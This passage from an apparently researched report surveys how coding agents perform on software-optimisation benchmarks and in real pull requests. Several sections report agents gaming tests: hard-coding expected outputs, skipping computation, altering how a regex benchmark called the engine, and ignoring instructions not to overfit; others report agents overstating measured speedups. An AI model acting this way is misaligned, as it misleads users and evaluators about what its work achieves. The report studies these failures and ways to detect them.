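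The raw results included speedups of 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×, but all three were exploits. The largest speedup that survived the checks was 23.5×. Cui and colleagues found seven exploits, most of which either produced the expected answers without doing the calculation or skipped part of what the program was supposed to do. In one case, the agent studied how the test ran the program and fitted the code to that procedure without changing the test.

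The researchers discarded these results and, in six of the seven cases, replaced them with a valid result from a new run that explicitly prohibited such shortcuts. Three of the new runs reached speedups of 10× to 13×, so the agent could make the code much faster without the shortcuts in those cases. The other three reached only 1.0× to 1.2×, though two of them were apparently on a task where no agent exceeded 1.3×.

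Six of the seven exploits came from GPT-5.5 and one from Kimi K2.6. Cui and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent may search harder and so find more shortcuts that the designers didn't expect. In PerfAgent's results, by contrast, the weaker model exploited the test more. But only one expert reviewed the cases, and only the suspicious ones, so an exploit with a modest speedup could easily have gone unnoticed. Seven is therefore a minimum count, and it is weak evidence about which models exploit tests most.

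Changing the scaffold seemed to make a large difference on some tasks. On a text-processing program, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a 23.5× speedup in OpenCode but only 1.04× in Claude Code. On a data engine, it did better in Claude Code, reaching 23.2× compared with 16.0× in OpenCode. Cui and colleagues conclude that benchmarks partly measure the scaffold, and that scores shouldn't be credited to the model alone.

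However, each of these figures comes from a single run. In the earlier side experiment, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached only 1.65× and 2.39× on this same data engine. Unless that experiment measured speedup differently, luck alone can change a result about as much as the scaffold appears to. The scaffold may well matter, as SWE-Perf's results suggest, but showing that here would take several runs of each combination.

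Published exploit rates for GSO and SWE-fficiency seem to cover no models released after 2025. GSO's best raw score has since risen to 44%. If exploits still accounted for one to five points, the leader's corrected score would be at least 39%. Most of the progress would then be real, but the order of the top three models could easily change. The corrected scores on GSO's leaderboard are therefore better for comparing recent models.

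### A regex engine that won its benchmark

The same problem occurs outside academic benchmarks. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes how an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, worked for a month with little supervision on the text-search engine mentioned earlier. This was a regex engine, which finds text that matches a pattern. The agent could use rebar, a fairly comprehensive public set of regex benchmarks, but was told not to overfit to it. It reported that its engine was 1.4× as fast as the standard regex engine for Rust, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine.

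Luu then tried the engine on a different set of benchmarks, from the text-search tool ripgrep. It was about 10× slower than the Rust engine, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. After Luu told the agent that a held-out benchmark would also count, the agent made its optimisations more general, which left the engine only 2.4× slower. It was still 4× slower on the searches Luu thought mattered most.

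Even the win on the public benchmark turned out to be false. The agent had changed how the benchmark called its engine. When called properly, the engine was 1.5× slower than Rust's instead of 1.4× faster. After a few more hours of work, the engine again appeared to be faster, but Luu quickly found more exploits, including a search that returned a count without reading the text. With those fixed, the engine was 1.4× slower than Rust's.

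Luu wrote the account quickly and warns that other errors probably remain. It also describes a single case without a control, so part of the improvement after the warning may have come from more work. Still, the agent had ignored a general instruction not to overfit, and a similar instruction that Shetty and colleagues give GSO's agents hasn't prevented exploits either. Benchmark designers could easily test whether it helps to tell agents that unseen workloads will decide the score.

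People exploited benchmarks long before language models. Luu gives the example of Sun, a computer maker that found a way to make one program in a standard processor benchmark run 12× as fast. Finding such exploits used to take skilled engineers a lot of time, but an agent can now do it in the background, even when its user wanted a real improvement.

### Where specialisation ends and overfitting begins

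Fitting code to a particular use can be good engineering. Luu later had an agent build part of the same regex engine into ripgrep, to speed up the kind of long search that Luu's own coding agent often ran. A few very simple searches became 2× to 4× as fast. On representative searches that Luu had held out, the gain was about 7%. That gain is modest but real, because those are the searches Luu wanted to speed up. In a benchmark, the workload usually represents many other uses, so a gain limited to that workload is worth little.

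Under Ma and colleagues' rule, a patch may treat large arrays differently from small ones, or integers differently from text, because users have such inputs too and engineers often optimise this way. It may not check what is calling it, since no user benefits from code that recognises a benchmark. This rule is easy to enforce, but it allows a fast path for arrays of exactly the size in the workload.

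Cui and colleagues propose a broader test, which is that a patch should give a similar speedup when the benchmark's data is replaced with equivalent data. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by comparing a public score, which the agent can see, with a private one. It labels a change as an exploit if only the public score improves. The first version of Luu's engine clearly fits that definition. But an honest optimisation can also fail to improve the private score, so the label doesn't show whether the agent was trying to exploit the test.

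Caches are the hardest cases, because their value depends on how often users repeat an operation. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-5.1 sped up the matplotlib rotation task from earlier by postponing the calculation until other code needed the result, which never happened in the workload. The detector flagged the patch as an exploit, and the measured speedup was misleading. But postponing work is a standard technique, and it could help someone who rotates an object several times before drawing it. A fair test would have to time a rotation followed by a drawing.

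Held-out workloads can settle many such questions. In three GSO tasks, PerfAgent's patch did well on the visible test but poorly on the hidden ones, while OpenHands's patch did well on both. SWE-fficiency would have counted all three PerfAgent patches as fast, because it times only the visible workload. *SWE-Opt* varies the workload's parameters systematically, which makes it harder for a patch that suits only one input size to score well. Chen and colleagues, in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, recommend that future benchmarks use workloads that agents can't fully see while they search.

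If a hidden workload repeats the same call on the same data, a cache can speed it up just as much as the visible one. Hidden workloads also become less useful with repeated use. The *ICST26 keynote* (2026), from a software-testing conference, explains that once developers check every change against the same benchmark, its score can rise while performance on a similar hidden benchmark stays flat or falls. An agent that receives a score from the hidden workloads after every attempt could overfit to them in the same way, so designers need to limit that feedback or keep replacing the workloads.

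## What performance work in real projects requires beyond the benchmark task

A benchmark task starts after someone has found a slow operation and written a script to time it, and it ends once the evaluation has timed the patch. An engineer who maintains a real project also has work to do before and after this. For example, they may have no slow script to start from. *Merged, Not Measured*, the study of agents' performance fixes mentioned earlier, cites research from 2013 in which developers found performance bugs far more often by reading code than by profiling it.

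| Step | What an engineer does | What the benchmarks test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Hears complaints, watches running times or reads the code | Nothing, because every task has a known slow operation |
| Choosing what to measure | Decides which users and inputs matter | Nothing, because the task supplies the workload or the target functions |
| Finding the bottleneck | Profiles the program and traces the cost to a function | Tested, except in SWE-Perf's oracle setting |
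| Changing the code | Writes the optimisation | Tested |
| Proving the gain | Times old and new code on realistic inputs and reports the result | The evaluation times the patch, and the agent's own evidence earns nothing |
| Weighing memory, readability and risk | Decides whether the gain is worth its costs | Mainly whether existing tests still pass, plus slowdowns elsewhere in FormulaCode |
| Getting the change accepted | Explains the patch and answers reviewers | Nothing |
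| Keeping the gain | Adds performance tests and watches later changes | Nothing |

The benchmarks fully test only two of the eight steps. Agents attempt more of them when they open pull requests on GitHub, which two studies from September and October 2026 examined. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 performance fixes that six agents proposed in 582 repositories up to October 2025. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, opened between December 2024 and June 2026. It matches the two groups by week and leaves out human pull requests that showed signs of AI help. Both studies build on AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests, so their results aren't fully independent.

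### Speeding up something that matters

An agent that chooses its own target can make something faster without helping anyone. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, GitHub's Copilot agent changed a monitoring tool to import some heavy libraries only when the first "INIT" command arrived. This cut the module's load time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer rejected the change, replying that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to import the libraries, only slightly later. The patch would have scored well on a benchmark that timed only the module load.

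In another case, Copilot changed ten files in a mod for the game Skyrim to cache the results of some lookups. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that it had overstated the gains. The reviewer also asked the repository's owner whether there was any evidence that the program spent much time in that code. The pull request closed four hours after Copilot opened it.

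The agents don't seem to lack optimisation techniques, since they try the same kinds as people. Peng and colleagues sorted the changes into 59 patterns, such as caching or replacing an algorithm, and found 44 of them in the agents' pull requests and 43 in the people's. About a third of the changes in each group concerned memory and the layout of data, and about a fifth concerned algorithms. Peng and colleagues didn't run the code, however, so they couldn't tell whether the agents apply these techniques as well as people do.

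### Proving the gain

About four fifths of the agents' pull requests, and about the same share of the people's, included some evidence that the change would help. Of those, 46.1% of the agents' and 57.2% of the people's used a benchmark as the main evidence. Agents more often argued from the code alone, for example that a loop now did less work (51.4% compared with 39.3%). Only about 2% in either group relied mainly on a profile.

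By the end of the period, agents used benchmarks about as often as people did. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of the agents' pull requests with evidence relied mainly on benchmarks, compared with 49.4% of the people's. A year later the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. But Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to write plausible benchmark reports without measuring any better. People don't set a high standard, since in both groups only about half of the pull requests with evidence contained a performance figure that the researchers' software could find.

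*Merged, Not Measured* reran rejected fixes that reported a measurement to test whether such figures could be reproduced. Of the 30 fixes sampled, 23 ran. A Claude Opus agent, which didn't know the outcome of the pull request, built the old and new code in a container and timed the same workload three times on each. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one, so a fix that claimed a 2× speedup had to reach 1.5×.

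Only six of the 23 claims met this lenient standard. Four more fixes made the code somewhat faster, and 13 failed. The median speedup was 1.02×. Of the 13 failures, six made the code slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change described. One change to a database query made it 80× slower on a table of 1,000 rows. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made a benchmark 57× slower, and the agent had profiled the same version of the code for both "before" and "after".

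These results may understate how well the agents do. The Claude agent had to write the workload itself for 16 of the 23 fixes, and model-written workloads can miss real gains, as they did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Rejected fixes are also likely to be worse than average.

The researchers therefore also reran 30 merged fixes with a stricter method, timing each version in 12 separate processes at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered a significant gain of at least 5% on the largest workload and met any claimed speedup. Three were faster but fell short of their claims, six showed no such gain, and three were slower. The two samples differ in selection and method, so comparing 18 of 30 with six of 23 doesn't show that maintainers recognise the fixes that work. The merged sample also favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains can easily vanish, so its failure rate may be higher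 than that of merged fixes in general.

Some gains depended on input size. One fix replaced a linear search through a list of keys with a binary search. The new search was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's own test and 4.8× faster on 600 keys. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many keys users have, which an agent can't learn from the code.

Measuring can also help an agent find a better fix. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2025 experiment on 81 performance bugs in Microsoft's .NET software, in which an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fixes.

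### Memory, readability and risk

Caching is the agents' most common remedy, but agents and people seldom report the extra memory it uses in their pull requests. Peng and colleagues found 96 pull requests that added caching or buffering and reported an improvement in speed, network use or data access. Only 17 also reported higher memory use, and the share was nearly the same for agents (18.2%) and people (17.1%). Reviewers therefore usually have to work out the extra memory use themselves.

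Faster code can also be subtly wrong. For the 30 merged fixes, the researchers generated extra tests of the changed lines and ran them on the code before and after each fix. Fourteen fixes changed the program's behaviour in a way that the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function should handle. One binary search missed a key when the keys were inserted in descending order. A change to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

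A benchmark can test patches more strictly than real code review does. SWE-fficiency runs thousands of existing tests against a typical patch, while the pull requests' own tests often couldn't detect the problem they were written for. In 17 of the 28 fixes where those tests ran on the old code, they also passed.

Readability is harder to measure, but the share of deleted lines in a patch gives some indication. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one. The difference also held among fixes by the same agent and among fixes to the same repository. A fix that rewrites existing code deletes roughly as much as it adds, while one that introduces a new cache mostly adds lines.

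In GitButler, a program for managing code changes, Copilot added a 140-line caching service with 14 methods to avoid repeated lookups of the user's name and email address. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache. The repository benchmarks would not penalise this duplication if the patch was fast and passed the tests.

### Getting the change accepted

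In Peng and colleagues' sample, maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. The agents' patches were larger, with a median of about 130 changed lines compared with 81, and some were probably worse. But the two groups also came from different mixes of repositories and contributors, and *Merged, Not Measured* suggests that these matter a lot, so the gap in merge rates can't be attributed to patch quality alone.

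The best predictor of whether maintainers merged a performance fix was the share of earlier agent pull requests they had merged. Maintainers who had merged at most 40% of those pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those who had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Maintainers also accepted 70% of fixes from agents with at least 20 pull requests already merged in the repository, compared with 37% from agents new to it. The researchers found no clear link between acceptance and the cause of the slowness, the tests in the fix, or whether the fix reported a measurement.

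Quality may still have mattered. The researchers showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair made up of one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and asked which it would merge. It picked the merged fix 33 times, mostly because that fix was easier to read, made more modest claims or added less new machinery. The model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, and a merged fix may look better because its author revised it after review. Still, the model apparently detected differences that the researchers' categories missed.

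Part of the gap in merge rates between agents and people also comes from who is allowed to merge. The researchers compared all pull requests from the first half of 2025, including those unrelated to performance, in five repositories that received many from both groups. Agents' pull requests, nearly all from a coding agent called Devin, had a merge rate of 41%, compared with 80% for people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Once approved, the two groups' pull requests had almost equal merge rates, 95% for agents and 96% for people. But 61% of the people's unapproved pull requests were also merged, usually by their own authors. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

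Whether a change gets merged can have little to do with the code itself. Devin opened a pull request to delete two redundant lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents. The pull request received an automated review after two minutes but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

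Maintainers can be as careless in merging patches as in rejecting them. They asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected cases and gave no reason in 61%. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js had Codex add a cache to avoid recalculating a spectrogram, and merged the patch four minutes after opening the pull request. The code checked a stored value that it never set, so it still recalculated the spectrogram every time. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent's patch works. This matters less for the benchmarks' reference patches, because the researchers timed those again before using them.

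### Keeping the gain

A later change can undo a speedup. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2017 study in which 19.6% of the examined changes to Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, introduced at least one significant slowdown. For RxJava, a Java library, the figure was 67.4%. Performance tests can help developers catch these slowdowns, but only 11% of the agents' fixes included a performance test or benchmark.

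A test for slowdowns is useful only if its time limit is reasonably tight. In the scheduling program Cal.com, Devin reduced the time to calculate available slots from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test that fails above two seconds. The test would catch a return to the old code, but it would still pass if the new calculation became 28 times slower. Copilot wrote a much looser test for the build tool Rsbuild, allowing 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 0.04 milliseconds even before the fix.

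This problem may grow as agents write more code. In *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*, Spier (2026) describes OpenAI's use of agents that work continuously on performance. ZenML's *Scaling Performance Engineering for ChatGPT at Hyperscale*, a summary of the same talk, explains that every new feature uses up part of a shared budget of time and hardware. Each change may use too little to notice, but the total grows more quickly when development is faster.

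### Projects where agents succeeded

Agents have produced large gains in projects where people set the goals and gave the agents good measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic used Claude to speed up its website, claude.ai, and its desktop app. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) reports 13 measurements from real users, covering actions such as opening the app or sending a message. Each figure is a 75th percentile, so three quarters of cases were at least that fast. On average, these times improved by 3.1×. On a fresh load of the website, the wait before the user could type fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55.

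Claude did much more in this project than a benchmark task requires. It analysed usage data to identify four activities that make up 95% of what users do, estimated how many milliseconds each proposed project would save, built benchmarks, wrote the changes and watched each release for slowdowns. It also proposed new projects, which took the gains far beyond the original targets.

People learned of the problem from user complaints, picked about 20 initial projects, set the targets, decided on trade-offs and approved every change. When the team reached 12 of its 13 targets by the third day, they set new ones and asked Claude for "WACKY ideas".

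One engineer asked whether Claude could avoid noisy timings by counting the processor instructions a program executes. Claude explained how to do this for some of the code, where a single run would be enough, and suggested other counts for the rest, such as how often the page recalculates its layout. Instruction counts don't capture time spent waiting for memory or the network, so the team still needed timings from real users to confirm the gains.

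Wang and colleagues write that the team merged more than 3,000 changes without a rollback or an incident that affected customers. That is over 200 a day, so reviewers can't have examined each change closely unless many people shared the work. The measurements from real users are better evidence of a useful speedup than a benchmark script would be. But the sprint wasn't compared with the work of engineers without Claude, and the software started out slow, which probably left many easy gains. The before-and-after figures are only two weeks apart, so they can't show whether the speedup lasted. Anthropic sells Claude and would have been less likely to publish an unsuccessful sprint.

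VieCut, the network program that agents made 8.9× as fast, was a harder starting point because experts had already tuned it for years. Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) report that VieCut had already beaten the previous fastest programs on real-world networks by up to 2.5× on one processor core and up to 12.9× in parallel. The researchers were working on their own software, so they knew which problem to choose and what would count as a real advance. Correctness was also unusually easy to check, since the smallest cut through a network has one correct size. The result is good evidence that agents can improve on expert work, but it doesn't show how they compare with the same experts given more time. Because it covers only one program, it also can't show how often the method fails.

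Individuals have had similar results. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) describes months of having agents write and speed up Rust versions of machine-learning algorithms. Woolf reports speedups of 2× to 20×, depending on the field. The wording of the goal made a big difference. When Woolf told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the code was as fast as it could be, the model adjusted a few settings and stopped. When Woolf required every benchmark to run at least 1.2× faster than a fixed baseline, the model reached that target and kept going.

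Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?* that a one-line prompt with a higher target reliably led agents to optimise further. Performance work therefore includes setting an ambitious but realistic target, which a person did in these cases.

Woolf also asked for tests on inputs of different sizes, banned Rust's "unsafe" features and told the agent not to tamper with the benchmarks. These are sensible precautions, but the agent could see the benchmarks it was optimising for, and Luu's regex engine shows how misleading such results can be. Woolf's libraries were also new, so there were no existing users to protect or maintainers to convince.

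*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) does give the number of attempts. Suwannik had a language model search for recently published algorithms that met certain criteria, then asked Claude Code to reproduce each result and improve on it. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven experiments, each within a working day. These are the agent's own reports, however, and many of the agents' claims in the pull-request study didn't hold up.

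### Tasks with a 20-hour limit

Some benchmarks now give agents much longer and more open-ended work. Proximal's FrontierSWE includes performance engineering among several kinds of technical project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks and allows up to 20 hours for each, compared with three hours in GSO and SWE-fficiency. Each model attempts every task five times and receives a score from 0 to 100%. The main result is the average, but the leaderboard also shows the best and worst attempts and a separate score for performance tasks.

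This is closer to the full job because an agent has 20 hours to plan, in which it can build its own measuring tools, abandon a design that doesn't work and try another. Five attempts also show how reliable the agent is, which SWE-fficiency can't measure with single attempts.

Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents at the time worked for an average of 11 hours on each of the first version's tasks, which included optimising a compiler, and solved almost none of them. These results cover all kinds of task, so they don't show how agents did on performance work. The second version's partial scores should be more informative, because an agent can make a program much faster and still miss a fixed goal.

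FrontierSWE supplies the problem and the scoring method. The agent doesn't have to find out what users need, persuade a maintainer to accept its change, or keep later changes from undoing the improvement.

### Is the tested part the hard part?

Ma and colleagues see the skill that SWE-fficiency tests as a foundation for performance engineering. That is reasonable, since noticing a slow operation doesn't help much if an agent can't make it faster. On this view, the benchmarks leave out the other steps because the basic skill should be tested first, and higher scores should lead to more useful work in real projects.

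The other view is that finding a worthwhile problem and judging the result are harder than writing the optimisation. The pull requests give this some support. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the code faster without breaking tests on 78% of SWE-fficiency's tasks. Yet in the pull-request study, which covers agents up to October 2025, nine of the 30 merged fixes had no significant gain or made the code slower. One likely reason is that an agent choosing its own target may pick code that can't be made faster. The comparison is rough, because the pull requests came from a mix of models and the samples weren't random.

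However, the claude.ai project suggests that this limit on agents isn't fixed. Claude chose the activities to measure and proposed many of the most productive projects itself. It had usage data and could ask the team about priorities, while an agent that opens a pull request on an unfamiliar project usually has only the code. Some of what looks like poor judgement in the pull requests may be a lack of information. Claude was also a newer model than those used for most of the pull requests.

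A good test would give agents a project with its usage data but no workload, let them decide what to improve, and have maintainers review their patches alongside engineers' patches without knowing who wrote which. Researchers could then measure the gains in real use a few months later. If the models with the highest benchmark scores also did best here, that would support Ma and colleagues' view. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or compared models' benchmark scores with how often their pull requests deliver the claimed speedups.
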